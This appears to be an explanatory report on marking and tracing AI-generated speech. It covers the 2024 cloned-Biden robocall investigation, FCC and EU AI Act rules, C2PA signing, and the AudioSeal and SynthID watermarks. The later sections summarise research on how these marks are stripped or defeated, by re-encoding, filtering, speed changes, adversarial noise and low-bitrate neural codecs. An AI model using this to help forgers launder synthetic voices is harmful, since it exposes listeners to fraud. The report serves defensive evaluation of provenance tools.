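# Watermarking and provenance for AI-generated audio and cloned voices

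## The 2024 Biden robocall and the ways to trace a synthetic voice

Voice cloning means generating speech that imitates a particular person's voice from a sample of it. A good clone can pass for a recording of the real speaker, so listeners who want to tell the two apart need to know the clip's provenance, meaning who or what made it and what has happened to it since. A company that generates speech can supply this information from the start by hiding a watermark in the sound, which software can read but people should not hear, or by attaching signed information about origin to the file. Other tools try to work out where a clip came from using the recording alone. Meta, Google and the voice-generation company ElevenLabs all offer one or both kinds of tool, and the European Union's AI Act requires many providers of generative AI to mark their systems' output.

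In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call that used a clone of President Joe Biden's voice. Federal and state authorities investigated the call at length, and their documents let readers distinguish the evidence that the voice was synthetic from the evidence that identified the man behind the call.

### The call

The calls went out on the evening of Sunday 21 January, two days before the state's presidential primary. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone networks, printed the message in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024). "It's important that you save your vote for the November election," the voice told Democrats, and later said, "Your vote makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday." This was false, since people who vote in a primary can still vote in November. The message also dismissed Republican tactics as "a bunch of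 malarkey", using a favourite word of Biden's.

By 7:12 p.m. the dialling company had placed 9,581 calls. These may have gone to far fewer people, because the man who ordered them told investigators that he had sent them to 5,000 registered Democrats.

That man was Steve Kramer, a political consultant. He wrote the script and emailed it on the Saturday morning to an acquaintance, a street magician from New Orleans who knew how to use AI tools. The magician sent back two versions of the recording a little over an hour later. Kramer's father paid him $150.

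Kramer also chose the number that would appear on voters' phones. It belonged to the household of a former state Democratic chair who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden and knew nothing about the calls. Kramer found the number in election filings. He said he wanted a New Hampshire number because people are more likely to answer one. Confused voters soon rang it back, including a woman who said she had just had a call from President Biden. The three voters who later sued Kramer had all realised that the call was fake, and all three voted.

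### How investigators traced it

The call was traceable, although Kramer had told the magician that "spoofing" it, or falsifying the caller ID, made that impossible. Spoofing changes the number on the recipient's screen, but each company that carries a call still knows which company or customer handed it over. The Industry Traceback Group, a telecoms consortium that traces calls back through carriers, identified Lingo Telecom as the first carrier for some of the calls. Lingo named its customer, Life Corporation. Life named Voice Broadcasting, a firm under common ownership that was using Life's equipment, and Voice Broadcasting's client was Kramer. For that last link, the FCC cites Life's subpoena response of 7 February, 16 days before the magician told his story to the press and 19 days before Kramer admitted his part. Emails contained the remaining evidence, including the script, the list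 of voters and the instruction to use the false number.

None of those records could show that the voice was synthetic. The White House press secretary established that the next day by confirming that the president had not recorded the message.

Pindrop, a voice-security company, analyzed the audio and concluded that ElevenLabs' text-to-speech engine had generated it. The FCC relied on this finding and on an NBC News report about the magician, which also named ElevenLabs. The two sources agree, so the attribution is fairly solid. But the engine has many customers, so Pindrop's result could not by itself have led anyone to Kramer.

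### What happened to Kramer and to Lingo

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024. It verified 3,000 of the calls, charged $1,000 for each and doubled the total because of the gravity of the offence. He had broken the Truth in Caller ID Act, which forbids sending misleading caller ID with intent to defraud or cause harm. A violation does not depend on the call's content, so a human impressionist using the same false number would have risked the same fine.

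In the criminal case, the state charged Kramer in May 2024 with 13 felony counts of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate, according to the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024). At trial he admitted creating the calls and, CBS News reported, testified that he meant them as a wake-up call about the dangers of AI. A Belknap County jury acquitted him on every charge in June 2025, as reported in New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025).

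The League of Women Voters and the three voters had also sued him in federal court, where the standard of proof is lower. Kramer never appeared. In a 2025 *Report and Recommendation*, a magistrate judge of the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire proposed finding him liable under the Voting Rights Act, the federal law on robocalls and two state election laws. The magistrate recommended tripling each voter's statutory damages from $2,500 to $7,500 because Kramer had acted knowingly. The court entered judgment in November 2025 and, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers at Free Speech For People, permanently barred him from running similar schemes. The three companies in the chain settled. According to the League, two of them, Life and Voice Broadcasting, acknowledged that the call "had the potential to intimidate voters".

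Kramer has said that he will pay neither the $22,500 nor the FCC's $6 million, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The FCC fine may be harder to collect. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *FCC v. AT&T*, a case about carriers' handling of location data, that an FCC fine creates no enforceable debt on its own. Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ’s Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026) explains that the Justice Department has to sue for the money, and the facts are then tried anew in court, before a jury if the defendant wants one.

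Lingo's offence was to give the fake Biden calls the wrong caller-ID grade. Under a scheme called STIR/SHAKEN, the US carrier that originates a call must attach a cryptographically signed grade to it. An "A" means that the carrier knows the customer and has verified the customer's link to the displayed number. A "B" means that it knows the customer but has not verified the number, and a "C" means that it has no relationship with whoever started the call. Lingo gave an "A" to 3,978 of the fake Biden calls. It relied on a certification from Life, a company it had dealt with for 16 years, that Life checked its own customers' numbers. Under the settlement in the FCC's *Order* (2024), Lingo paid $1 million, half the penalty the agency first proposed, and accepted stricter procedures.

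### The law on AI voices in phone calls

On 8 February 2024, 18 days after the calls, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". Anyone making a call with an AI-generated voice therefore needs the recipient's prior express consent, except in emergencies and for certain exempt calls.

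The ruling governs calls. It places no duty on the companies that generate voices and does not require a watermark or other mark in the sound. The case against Kramer did not need the ruling, because his message was a recording and the Act already covered it as "prerecorded", however the voice was produced. The ruling matters more for software that speaks live and composes its answers during the call. Nothing in such a call is prerecorded, so the need for consent depends on whether the voice counts as "artificial".

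That reading became less secure in June 2025, when the Supreme Court decided *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson*, a case about faxes. NCLC's *Supreme Court TCPA Ruling Restricts FCC's Power* recounts that the FCC had interpreted the Act to exclude online fax services, which undercut a class action already under way. The justices held that district courts are "not bound by the FCC's interpretation" and must interpret the statute themselves. The AI ruling is also an FCC interpretation of the Act, and Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Why Does the TCPA Equal Chaos* (2025) lists it among the FCC orders now open to challenge. In TCPAWorld's *AI Calls After McLaughlin* (2025), a lawyer advised that callers using AI voices still need consent.

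Courts have since used their new freedom on neighbouring questions, with mixed results:

- In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the FCC's demand for written consent to telemarketing calls with artificial or prerecorded voices. Spoken consent is enough, the judges held in a case described in Womble Bond Dickinson's *Fifth Circuit Rejects Application of FCC’s Prior Express Written Consent Requirement*.
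- A federal court in Georgia decided that text messages fall outside the Act's rules on telephone calls, according to the law firm Kelley Drye. A New Jersey court reached the opposite result, as Backman and Taub (2026), in *“A Text Is a Call”?*, report.

In the New Hampshire civil case, which also came after *McLaughlin*, the magistrate found Kramer liable under the Act's own words and did not cite the AI ruling. The consent requirement therefore looks safe for a cloned voice played from a file, even if a court rejects the FCC's view of AI. For a live synthetic voice, there is still a good argument that the requirement applies under the ordinary meaning of "artificial", but a judge would have to accept it.

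Apart from consent, existing FCC rules require artificial and prerecorded messages to identify the caller. The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), published that September, proposed to define AI-generated calls and require callers to disclose them. The agency does not appear to have adopted the proposal. A later proposal, the FCC's *Advanced Methods To Target and Eliminate Robocalls* (2025), concerns better information about who is calling, not marks in the audio.

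In August 2026 the conservative group Club for Growth asked the FCC to loosen its rules and let political callers use artificial voices, including AI-generated ones, in calls to cellphones without prior consent. The group argued that the current limits are outdated and restrict free speech, according to ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). Opponents cited the New Hampshire robocall. By late October, days before the midterm elections, an FCC spokesperson had told Reuters that there were "zero plans" to act on the request, according to Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026).

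### Four ways to trace audio

Investigators solved the New Hampshire case with telephone records, which exist only for telephone calls. A clip on social media or in a messaging app has no chain of carriers to trace, so investigators have only the file and its sound to work from. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-generated Audio Content* (Serra, Araz and colleagues, 2026), a study for the European Commission, separates three activities that people often confuse. Marking is adding information, at or near the moment of generation, that signals an AI origin. Detection is checking whether such a mark is present and intact. Identification is working out the origin of a recording even if nobody marked it. Two of the four methods below depend on marking, and two are forms of identification.

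**Watermark.** The company that generates the audio alters the sound very slightly, and software called a detector can later search for that particular watermark. Meta's AudioSeal is one example. Because the mark is part of the sound, it can in principle survive a change of file format. Serra and colleagues consider the weak points to be limited robustness to processing and a lack of interoperability.

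**Signed metadata.** This method attaches information about a file's origin to the file, with a cryptographic signature that exposes later tampering. C2PA, an industry standard, works this way. The method is easy to adopt, but anyone can strip the information off and leave the audio untouched. Signatures in general also prove only who vouched for a statement, not that the statement is true, as Lingo's "A" grades illustrate.

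A classifier estimates whether a recording is synthetic, and sometimes which system made it, from traces of the generation process. It doesn't need a watermark, so it can be applied to any clip, including one whose maker wanted to hide its origin. Pindrop analyzed the Biden call this way, and ElevenLabs offers a classifier for speech from its own system. Classifiers tend to do worse on generators that weren't in their training data, and a determined adversary can manipulate the traces.

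**Fingerprint matching** computes a compact summary of a recording and compares it with a database of known recordings, much as the app Shazam recognises a song. It doesn't require adding anything to the audio beforehand. A phone company or platform with the Biden message in its database could recognise another copy of it. The same voice reading a new script would not match, because the method can find only recordings already in the database.

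Serra and colleagues found that no single method meets all the AI Act's requirements. They recommend combining signed metadata, watermarks and forensic analysis, and adding fingerprints where a good reference database exists.

Any of these tools can make two kinds of error, so a single accuracy figure is not enough to judge them by. The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of marked or synthetic clips that a tool flags. The false positive rate is the share of unmarked or genuine clips that it flags. Suppose a classifier examines 100 synthetic clips and 900 genuine ones, and flags 90 of the synthetic clips and 18 of the genuine ones. Its true positive rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 2%. Someone with a flagged clip needs to know the precision, which is the share of flagged clips that are synthetic. Here it is 90 out of 108, or about 83%. The same tool would have lower precision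 on a batch with a smaller proportion of fakes.

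## Adding marks when the audio is generated

A company that generates speech can add signed metadata, a watermark or both. Metadata is easier to lose than a watermark, but it has room for a full statement of who made the recording and when. A watermark holds very little data; AudioSeal's carries at most 16 bits, the size of two typed characters. Google uses both methods, and EU rules now push other companies to do the same.

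### Signing a file with C2PA

The C2PA standard takes its name from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and Google. Software that follows the standard writes a block of data called a manifest into the file. For a cloned voice, the manifest might record that an AI model created the audio, along with the company's name and the time of creation. The software puts the manifest in a WAV file as a section separate from the sound data, and in an MP3 as part of the tag that also holds the title and artist.

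To sign a file, the software computes a hash of its contents, leaving out the space reserved for the manifest. A hash is a short string computed from data so that even a tiny change to the data produces a different string. The software puts the hash into the manifest with the statements about origin, signs the result with the company's private key and adds a certificate that identifies the key's owner. Anyone can later recompute the hash, compare it with the stored one and verify the signature. If both checks succeed, nobody has altered the audio or the statements since the company signed them.

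Re-encoding defeats this. When a messaging app converts a signed WAV file to a compressed format, it writes a new file that sounds almost the same but consists of entirely different bytes. If the app copied the old manifest across, the hash would no longer match and the check would fail. More often, the app doesn't support C2PA and drops the manifest. That is worse for the listener, because a failed check is at least a warning, while a file without a manifest looks like any ordinary recording.

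An editing program that supports C2PA can avoid the break by signing a new manifest that includes the old one as a record of the source, but every program that handles the file has to support the standard. As a fallback, the standard allows a watermark in the sound to carry an identifier, which a lookup service uses to find a stored copy of the manifest. This only works if the watermark survives and has room for the identifier.

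### The EU's marking duty

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, taking account of cost and the state of the art.

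Guidelines from the European Commission (2026) list realistic speech in a specific person's voice among the outputs that must be marked. The company that provides the system must add the mark, even when the user is a private person making a joke for friends. This rule also covers complete systems released under an open-source licence. It does not cover bare models, although the Commission encourages their developers to build marking in. This leaves a sizeable gap for voice cloning, since someone who can assemble a tool from a downloaded model can easily produce unmarked speech.

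The guidelines also exempt custom voices that people with disabilities use to speak, because the technology does not change the meaning of what they say. Live audio that nobody records may also go unmarked if marking is not technically feasible and the listeners know that AI is generating it. An AI agent on the telephone must separately tell people that it is AI, and an inaudible watermark does not satisfy that requirement.

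The marking duty took effect on 2 August 2026. A European Union amendment adopted in July gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply, and that deadline has passed. Providers do not have to mark audio generated before 2 August. Those that break the rule risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

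*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) explains in more detail how a provider can comply with Article 50(2). Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have formally judged the Code adequate for demonstrating compliance. The Commission lists Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories.

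For audio, the Code requires at least two layers of marking:

- signed and time-stamped metadata, wherever the file format can hold it
- an imperceptible watermark in the sound itself.

This rule applies as long as no single technique can meet all four legal requirements. A company may use one technique if it can prove that the technique performs at least as well. Fingerprints and logs of generated audio are optional and not enough on their own.

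The marks must survive ordinary processing to the extent technically feasible. The Code's examples include recompression, pitch shifting, time stretching, and playback through a loudspeaker into a microphone. But the Code sets no required error rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories test against their own, so two companies could both report success after measuring different things.

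The Code also has weak requirements for preserving metadata. Signatories must try to preserve existing metadata when someone feeds a marked file into their AI systems, but the Code only encourages platforms and search engines, where most people will come across a clip, to preserve it.

The Code sets a later deadline, 2 February 2027, for interoperability. At present, a person with an unfamiliar clip might have to try one company's detector after another. By the deadline, signatories must do at least one of the following: support a standard interface that sends a query to the relevant detectors, put a publicly readable signpost in the audio that indicates which detector to use, join a shared detection service, or adopt another solution that works comparably well. The deadline binds only signatories, but Article 50(2) already requires interoperability from every provider as far as feasible.

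### How AudioSeal works

San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*, introduced AudioSeal, which consists of two neural networks. The generator takes a speech waveform *s* and produces a faint second waveform *δ* of the same length. Adding them gives the marked audio:

$$s_w = s + \delta$$

AudioSeal's generator creates a watermark that can be added to speech from any system. The audio has 16,000 samples per second, and the generator supplies a small number to add to each one. The detector then estimates, for each sample in a recording, the probability that the watermark is present. To judge a whole clip, the software averages these probabilities and, by default, flags the clip if the average exceeds 0.5.

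Training adjusts the generator and detector networks together, using one-second clips from 4,500 hours of recorded speech, until the generator produces marks that the detector can find and people can hardly hear.

Masking removes the mark from parts of the training clips so that the detector learns where a mark begins and ends. The training software picks five stretches of a tenth of a second in each marked clip. In each stretch, it restores the original speech (40% probability), inserts silence (20%), inserts a piece of another recording (20%), or leaves the mark alone (20%). The detector is trained to label every audio sample as marked or unmarked. This lets it find a few synthetic words inside a longer genuine recording, which matters because one changed word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

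**Editing.** The software also alters the training clips, for instance by filtering them, adding noise or an echo, or slowing them down. It more often uses the edits that the detector handles badly. MP3 compression is harder to include because training depends on calculating how a small change in the mark would affect the detector's output, and the rounding inside an MP3 encoder blocks that calculation. The software therefore runs the real compression, but treats that step as if it had changed nothing when it works backwards to adjust the generator.

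**Loudness.** Several penalties, or losses, discourage audible marks. The new one exploits auditory masking, the ear's failure to notice a quiet sound when a louder one occurs at the same moment and in the same frequency range. The software divides the speech and the mark into frequency bands *b* and short time windows *w*. For each combination it subtracts the loudness of the speech from the loudness of the mark:

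$$l_b^w = \text{Loudness}(\delta_b^w) - \text{Loudness}(s_b^w)$$

The loss is a weighted sum of the differences in loudness between the mark and the speech, with far more weight on the places where the mark stands out most. If the mark is 10 decibels below the speech in one place and 30 below it in another, nearly all the weight falls on the first. Making the mark quieter in the second place would not help, because people already cannot hear it there. The generator therefore learns to put most of the mark where the speech is strong.

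**Payload.** AudioSeal can optionally carry a 16-bit message, which allows 65,536 values. The generator has a learned pattern for each bit value in each position. It adds up the patterns for the chosen message and repeats the sum along the clip. The detector also returns 16 values for every sample. The software averages these over the parts flagged as marked and picks the known identifier with the fewest mismatched bits.

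The yes-or-no output is separate from the message, a deliberate change from earlier systems. Those systems came from copyright protection, where the software could assume that a mark was present and only had to read it. Such a decoder returns a string of bits even when a recording is unmarked. In theory those bits are random, with zeros and ones equally likely, so a designer can calculate how often they would match a real message by chance. San Roman and colleagues ran 10,000 genuine clips through WavMark, a leading watermark of the time, and found that its output was biased towards zeros. A message made mostly of zeros would therefore produce more false alarms than the calculation predicts.

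### AudioSeal's results in 2024

The same team compared AudioSeal with WavMark. In the listening test, people rated each sample from 0 to 100, and unmarked speech scored 80.5. The overlap score measures how well a detector locates one marked second in ten seconds of audio. It is the time that is both marked and flagged, divided by the time that is marked or flagged, so a perfect score is 1.

| | AudioSeal | WavMark |
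|---|---|---|
| Listening score | 77.1 ± 6.4 | 71.5 ± 7.2 |
| Power of speech relative to mark | about 400 to 1 | about 6,700 to 1 |
| Overlap score | 0.99 (0.80 in the appendix) | 0.35 |
| Time to check an unmarked clip | 3.25 ms | 1,711 ms |
| Time to check a marked clip | 3.30 ms | 106 ms |
| Time to add the mark | 7.4 ms | 105 ms |

The margins on the listening scores overlap, so the test does not firmly establish that AudioSeal sounds better. It does suggest that marked speech is hard to tell from unmarked speech, even though AudioSeal's mark has roughly 17 times the power of WavMark's. The loudness loss appears to make the mark harder to hear.

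The overlap score is uncertain because the main text gives 0.99, but a table in the appendix gives 0.80 for what is described as the same test. A detector would score 0.80 if, for example, it flagged the right second plus an extra quarter of a second. Even at 0.80, the detector would locate marks far more precisely than WavMark, which is only accurate to the nearest second or so.

AudioSeal's detector is 485 times faster than WavMark's on unmarked audio, which is the figure often quoted, and 35 times faster on marked audio. WavMark searches for a synchronisation pattern by moving a one-second window along the recording in steps of a twentieth of a second. When it finds the pattern, it can jump ahead by a full second, but in an unmarked recording it has to try every position. AudioSeal reads the clip once in either case. The larger figure is the relevant one for a social media platform, where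 most uploads carry no mark.

These results describe the original 2024 model. Meta has since released updated versions, including one that can mark audio as it streams.

Research on attacks also suggests a conflict with the EU's plans for detectors. San Roman and colleagues attacked their own watermark, AudioSeal, by adding carefully computed noise. When the attack used the detector's weights, it increased the detection error by around 80% while the speech still sounded good. Attackers without the weights had to damage the sound much more. The team therefore recommends keeping the weights confidential, though Meta has published a set for anyone to download. The European Commission wants standard detectors that any third party can implement and, ideally, run on their own device. If a detector works like AudioSeal's, running it on people's phones means giving them the weights. The Code lets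 signatories restrict access where open access would weaken the watermark, and an online service can keep the weights on the company's servers. But listeners then have to upload the recording and depend on the company to keep the service running.

### What Google has disclosed about SynthID

SynthID is Google's family of watermarks for AI-generated text, images, video and audio. The audio version appeared in November 2023 with Lyria, a music model from Google DeepMind. One of Lyria's first uses was a YouTube experiment that let selected creators make short songs in the AI-generated voices of singers who had agreed to take part.

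Google's launch announcement outlined the method. The software converts the waveform into a spectrogram, a two-dimensional picture of how strong each frequency is at each moment. It adds the watermark to the spectrogram and converts the result back into a waveform. AudioSeal's generator outputs a waveform directly, although its loudness loss also compares sounds by time and frequency. Google said that people should not be able to hear the mark and that its detector can look for marked parts within a track.

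The announcement left out most of what an outsider would need to evaluate the system. Google published the method behind its text watermark in *Nature* in 2024, but it does not appear to have released a comparable paper on audio. It has not disclosed the design of the networks, the size of any payload, listening scores or false positive rates, so outsiders cannot compare SynthID with the systems in the table above. These omissions don't mean that SynthID is worse than AudioSeal, and Google may have good security reasons for some of them.

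The gap matters more as SynthID spreads. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as SynthID partners.

### Audibility, robustness and payload

A stronger mark is easier to detect after noise or compression has damaged the audio, but it is also easier to hear. Auditory masking reduces this conflict, but the mark can only be strong where the speech is loud, and pauses provide very little masking.

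Hiding the mark under the speech also determines which edits can remove it. AudioSeal's mark is mostly in the lower frequencies, where the voice has most of its energy, while WavMark uses higher ones. When San Roman and colleagues removed everything below 1,500 hertz, AudioSeal's accuracy fell to 70% (guessing would score 50%), while WavMark's stayed at 100%. Removing everything above 1,500 hertz reversed the results. AudioSeal's choice of frequencies is better for speech, because cutting the low frequencies badly degrades a voice and a forger therefore has less reason to do it.

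A larger payload also makes a mark less robust, because all the bits have to share the same energy and the same stretch of sound. A mark that only has to be detected can use all of its energy for detection. WavMark encodes 32 bits in each second of audio, with 10 used for the synchronisation pattern and 22 left for the message. AudioSeal carries fewer bits, and its training gives ten times as much weight to detecting the mark as to reading the message.

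AudioSeal detects its watermark more reliably than it reads the message identifying the model version. In one test, the team tried to match five-second clips, after various edits, to one of 10,000 possible model versions. They set the detector to flag one unmarked clip in 1,000 by mistake. AudioSeal found the mark and named the right version for 56.4% of clips, compared with 54.4% for WavMark. But among the clips it flagged, it named the wrong version 11.8% of the time, compared with 4.0% for WavMark. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's introduction, which describes attribution among 1,000 models as almost perfect even after editing.

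Sixteen bits are plenty for naming a model version but too few to give each of a million users a separate number, which takes 20 bits, or to point to the C2PA manifest of one file among many millions. A longer payload could do either but would somewhat reduce robustness or sound quality. In the New Hampshire case, a payload with an account number might have led investigators directly to the magician who made the recording. EU law does not require the mark to identify the creator. According to the European Commission's guidelines, the marking duty concerns how content was made, not who made it, and providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose.

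## What compression, phone lines and re-recording do to a watermark

Before anyone checks a watermarked clip, an app may have compressed it, a phone network may have removed some of its frequencies, or someone may have played it aloud and recorded the result. The detector has to find the watermark in what remains. Published tests consistently show that ordinary MP3 compression does little harm to the better watermarks and that some neural codecs erase nearly all of them. Results conflict for several changes in between, partly because researchers set their detectors differently.

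### AudioSeal's own tests

San Roman and colleagues tested AudioSeal on 10,000 marked and 10,000 unmarked clips, each ten seconds long. They applied the same edit to both groups and measured the share of clips the detector classified correctly. Random guessing would score 50%. Bitrates are in kilobits per second (kbps).

| Edit | AudioSeal | WavMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| MP3 at 32 kbps | 100% | 100% |
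| AAC at 64 kbps | 100% | 100% |
| EnCodec, a neural codec | 98% | 51% |
| Playback 25% faster | 99% | 50% |
| White noise | 91% | 50% |
| Keep only 500–5,000 hertz | 100% | 100% |
| Keep only what is below 500 hertz | 99% | 50% |
| Keep only what is above 1,500 hertz | 61% | 100% |

MP3 and AAC save space by storing parts of the sound less precisely, but the decoded waveform still follows the original fairly closely. AudioSeal's training included both formats, at the relatively mild setting of 128 kbps.

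The 61% in the last row is close to useless. The detector flagged 82% of the marked clips, but it also flagged 60% of the unmarked ones. (The 70% figure for the same cut-off comes from the paper's appendix.)

These scores are somewhat inflated because the team picked the most accurate threshold for each edit. A detector in everyday use has to work with one threshold, since the edits made to a clip are unknown. In *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis*, Brulec, Karawade and Kinzinger (2026) left AudioSeal's detector at its standard setting and added white noise with a hundredth of the speech's power. The detector found only 52% of the marked clips, with no false positives. In *Deep Audio Watermarks are Shallow*, O'Reilly, Pardo and colleagues (2025) used the same noise level but reset the threshold after each edit to allow 1% false positives. AudioSeal then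 found every marked clip. The difference in thresholds probably explains much of that gap.

Test results conflict on whether AudioSeal's watermark survives changes in playback speed. O'Reilly and colleagues changed the speed by no more than 5%, and AudioSeal found just 15% of the marked clips. In *NeuMark*, Wu, Huang and Toda (2026) varied the speed by up to 20% and measured 51% accuracy, which is about chance. Neither paper explains why its result differs from the 99% in the original test. Because two outside teams reported failure, it would be unwise to count on AudioSeal's mark surviving in a sped-up video.

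### Phone lines

A traditional phone line carries frequencies from roughly 300 to 3,400 hertz. It uses 8,000 samples per second, half of AudioSeal's rate, so it cannot represent anything above 4,000 hertz. Mobile networks compress calls with speech codecs, which save data by describing the voice with a simplified model of how people produce speech. Some of the data may also be lost in transit.

Phone lines remove low frequencies, but the filter behind AudioSeal's 61% result cut everything below 1,500 hertz, five times the lower limit of a phone line. The test that kept 500 to 5,000 hertz is a better guide to the effect of the phone line's lower limit, and AudioSeal scored 100% on it.

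O'Reilly and colleagues removed all sound above 4,000 hertz, as did Juvela (2026) in *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, and AudioSeal's detector found every marked clip in both studies. Detection of another scheme, Collaborative Watermark, dropped to zero in O'Reilly's test, so it evidently depends on the higher frequencies. Chernin and Fetaya (2026), in *CRAW*, reduced clips to 8,000 samples per second and converted them back, and four of the five existing watermarks they tried were almost unaffected.

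Less is known about the effect of speech codecs. AudioSeal survived Opus, a codec common in internet calls, at 24 kbps. None of these studies tested the codecs of mobile networks, which can run at half that rate or less, but Chernin and Fetaya compressed clips to MP3 at only 8 kbps. AudioSeal's F1 score for detection, which combines recall and precision and equals 1 when both are perfect, fell to 0.86, and WavMark's fell to zero. Calling software may also run noise suppression, which Chernin and Fetaya list with neural codecs among the routine processing that defeats existing marks.

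A real call applies all of this at once, and separate tests don't show the combined effect. Some researchers have designed watermarks specifically for calls:

- Pindrop's *Robust Spread Spectrum Speech Watermarking Using Linear Prediction and Deep Spectral Shaping* adapts an older watermarking technique to call centres. The researchers marked high-quality speech, then tried to read the mark after simulated noise, a lower sampling rate and a codec.
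- *CallShield* (2026) hides authentication messages in live speech. Two people who have shared a secret key in advance can use it to confirm each other's identity over an ordinary phone network.

CallShield's mark shows that a caller is genuine, so a bad line that damages it would make a real person fail the check. The same damage to a mark that identifies synthetic speech lets the fake pass. Neither system shows how well a detector would read AudioSeal or SynthID after a real call. For AudioSeal, the narrow frequency band is unlikely to be the main problem, but the speech codec could well be.

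### Why neural codecs erase marks

Watermarks are often hidden in the same parts of a recording that codecs discard. Juvela and Wang (2024) point out in *Audio Codec Augmentation for Robust Collaborative Watermarking of Speech Synthesis* that watermark designers often use the same kind of model of human hearing to hide information that codec designers use to decide what to remove. A codec that discarded everything people can't hear would remove any inaudible watermark, but MP3 is far from that efficient.

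A neural codec uses one network to convert speech into a compact series of numbers, called latents. It replaces these with the nearest entries from a learned table, and a second network generates a new waveform from the entries. At low bitrates the entries preserve little fine detail, so the second network fills in plausible detail. The result sounds like the same person saying the same words, but it lacks the detail that held the watermark.

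O'Reilly and colleagues ran five watermarks through eight neural codecs, using 200 five-second clips. AudioSeal's detector found every marked clip after the three codecs that ran at 8 kbps or more. After the five that ran at 6.9 kbps or less, it never found more than 1%, which is no better than chance because it also flagged 1% of unmarked clips. Software that predicts listeners' ratings still gave the speech about 4.6 or more out of 5. WavMark did not survive any of the eight codecs.

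Collaborative Watermark kept detection rates of 37% to 44% after three of the four lowest-bitrate codecs, which is well above chance but too low to rely on. This conflicts with the paper's conclusion that low-bitrate speech codecs reduce detection of every watermark to nearly zero.

A second benchmark supports the general finding. In *A Comprehensive Real-World Assessment of Audio Watermarking Algorithms*, Özer, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared four watermarks on speech, music and environmental sounds. Neural compression was the hardest test, even for schemes whose training had included it. They also found that turning the waveform upside down, which people generally can't hear, badly affected some schemes. An edit's audible effect is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the watermark.

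Training a watermark against one codec gives it little protection from others. Juvela trained seven versions of the same watermark, five of them with a single neural codec each. The version trained with EnCodec detected 99.7% of marked clips after EnCodec, but only 6.8% after the codec DAC and 1.1% after Mimi, another codec. It detected only 21% of marked clips that had not gone through any codec, probably because its detector was never trained on unprocessed audio. The version trained with Mimi detected 96.7% after Mimi and 2.3% after a fourth codec, SNAC. Codecs differ in design and training, so they preserve different details, and training against one codec can place the mark in details that others may discard.

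Even with a single codec, detection depends on the bitrate and the number of passes, so the 98% in AudioSeal's original test describes one pass through one codec at one setting. Juvela found that AudioSeal detected 99.2% of marked clips after EnCodec at 12 kbps but 62.7% at 6 kbps. Brulec and colleagues passed clips through EnCodec repeatedly at 24 kbps, and AudioSeal's detection rate fell from 100% after one pass to 88% after two, 39% after three and 11% after four.

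O'Reilly and colleagues warn that media platforms could unintentionally erase watermarks from everything they carry if they adopt low-bitrate neural codecs for their efficiency.

### New designs and what they cost

Researchers published several codec-resistant watermarks in 2026. Some teams trained the mark against more demanding codecs. Others put it into a codec's latents, on the theory that other codecs will preserve the same information.

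The table gives each design's result, with AudioSeal's result from the same study in brackets. PESQ is a software measure that estimates speech quality by comparing a clip with the original recording, and an unaltered clip scores about 4.6.

| Design | After EnCodec at 6 kbps | After the hardest single codec tested | PESQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAW, Chernin and Fetaya (F1) | 0.99 (0.15) | 0.83 (0.02) | 3.99 (4.25) |
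| Mimi and SNAC training, Juvela (share found) | 98% (63%) | 63% (2%) | 4.39 (4.34) |
| DeltaMark, Brulec and colleagues (share found) | 93% (61%) | 7% (0%) | 3.32 (4.48) |
| NeuMark, most robust version, Wu and colleagues (accuracy, chance is 50%) | 95% (68%) | 50% (50%) | 2.32 (4.43) |

The rows use different measures, clips and codecs, so they don't provide a ranking.

CRAW has the strongest codec results, but its lead over AudioSeal is exaggerated. Chernin and Fetaya's CRAW paper scores every system by how many bits of the hidden message it recovers, and reports an F1 of 0.15 for AudioSeal at one EnCodec setting. At the same setting, Juvela and Brulec's team found about 60% of marked clips using AudioSeal's separate detection output, which is more reliable than its message.

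The PESQ score also calls for caution. Training against codecs and other distortions first cut it from 4.02 to 3.06. The team then changed how the detector combines evidence over time, removed the mark from the tenth of the spectrogram where it lowered PESQ most, and repeated each bit of the message three times to compensate for the removal. These changes brought PESQ back to about 4.0. Because the software used PESQ to choose where to remove the mark, the score will tend to overstate the audio quality, and the paper reports no listening test. CRAW's default message is also only 10 bits long, compared with AudioSeal's 16. Even so, CRAW scored 0.83 after TiCodec, a 3 kbps codec it wasn't trained on, while DeltaMark found only 7% of marked clips after the same codec.

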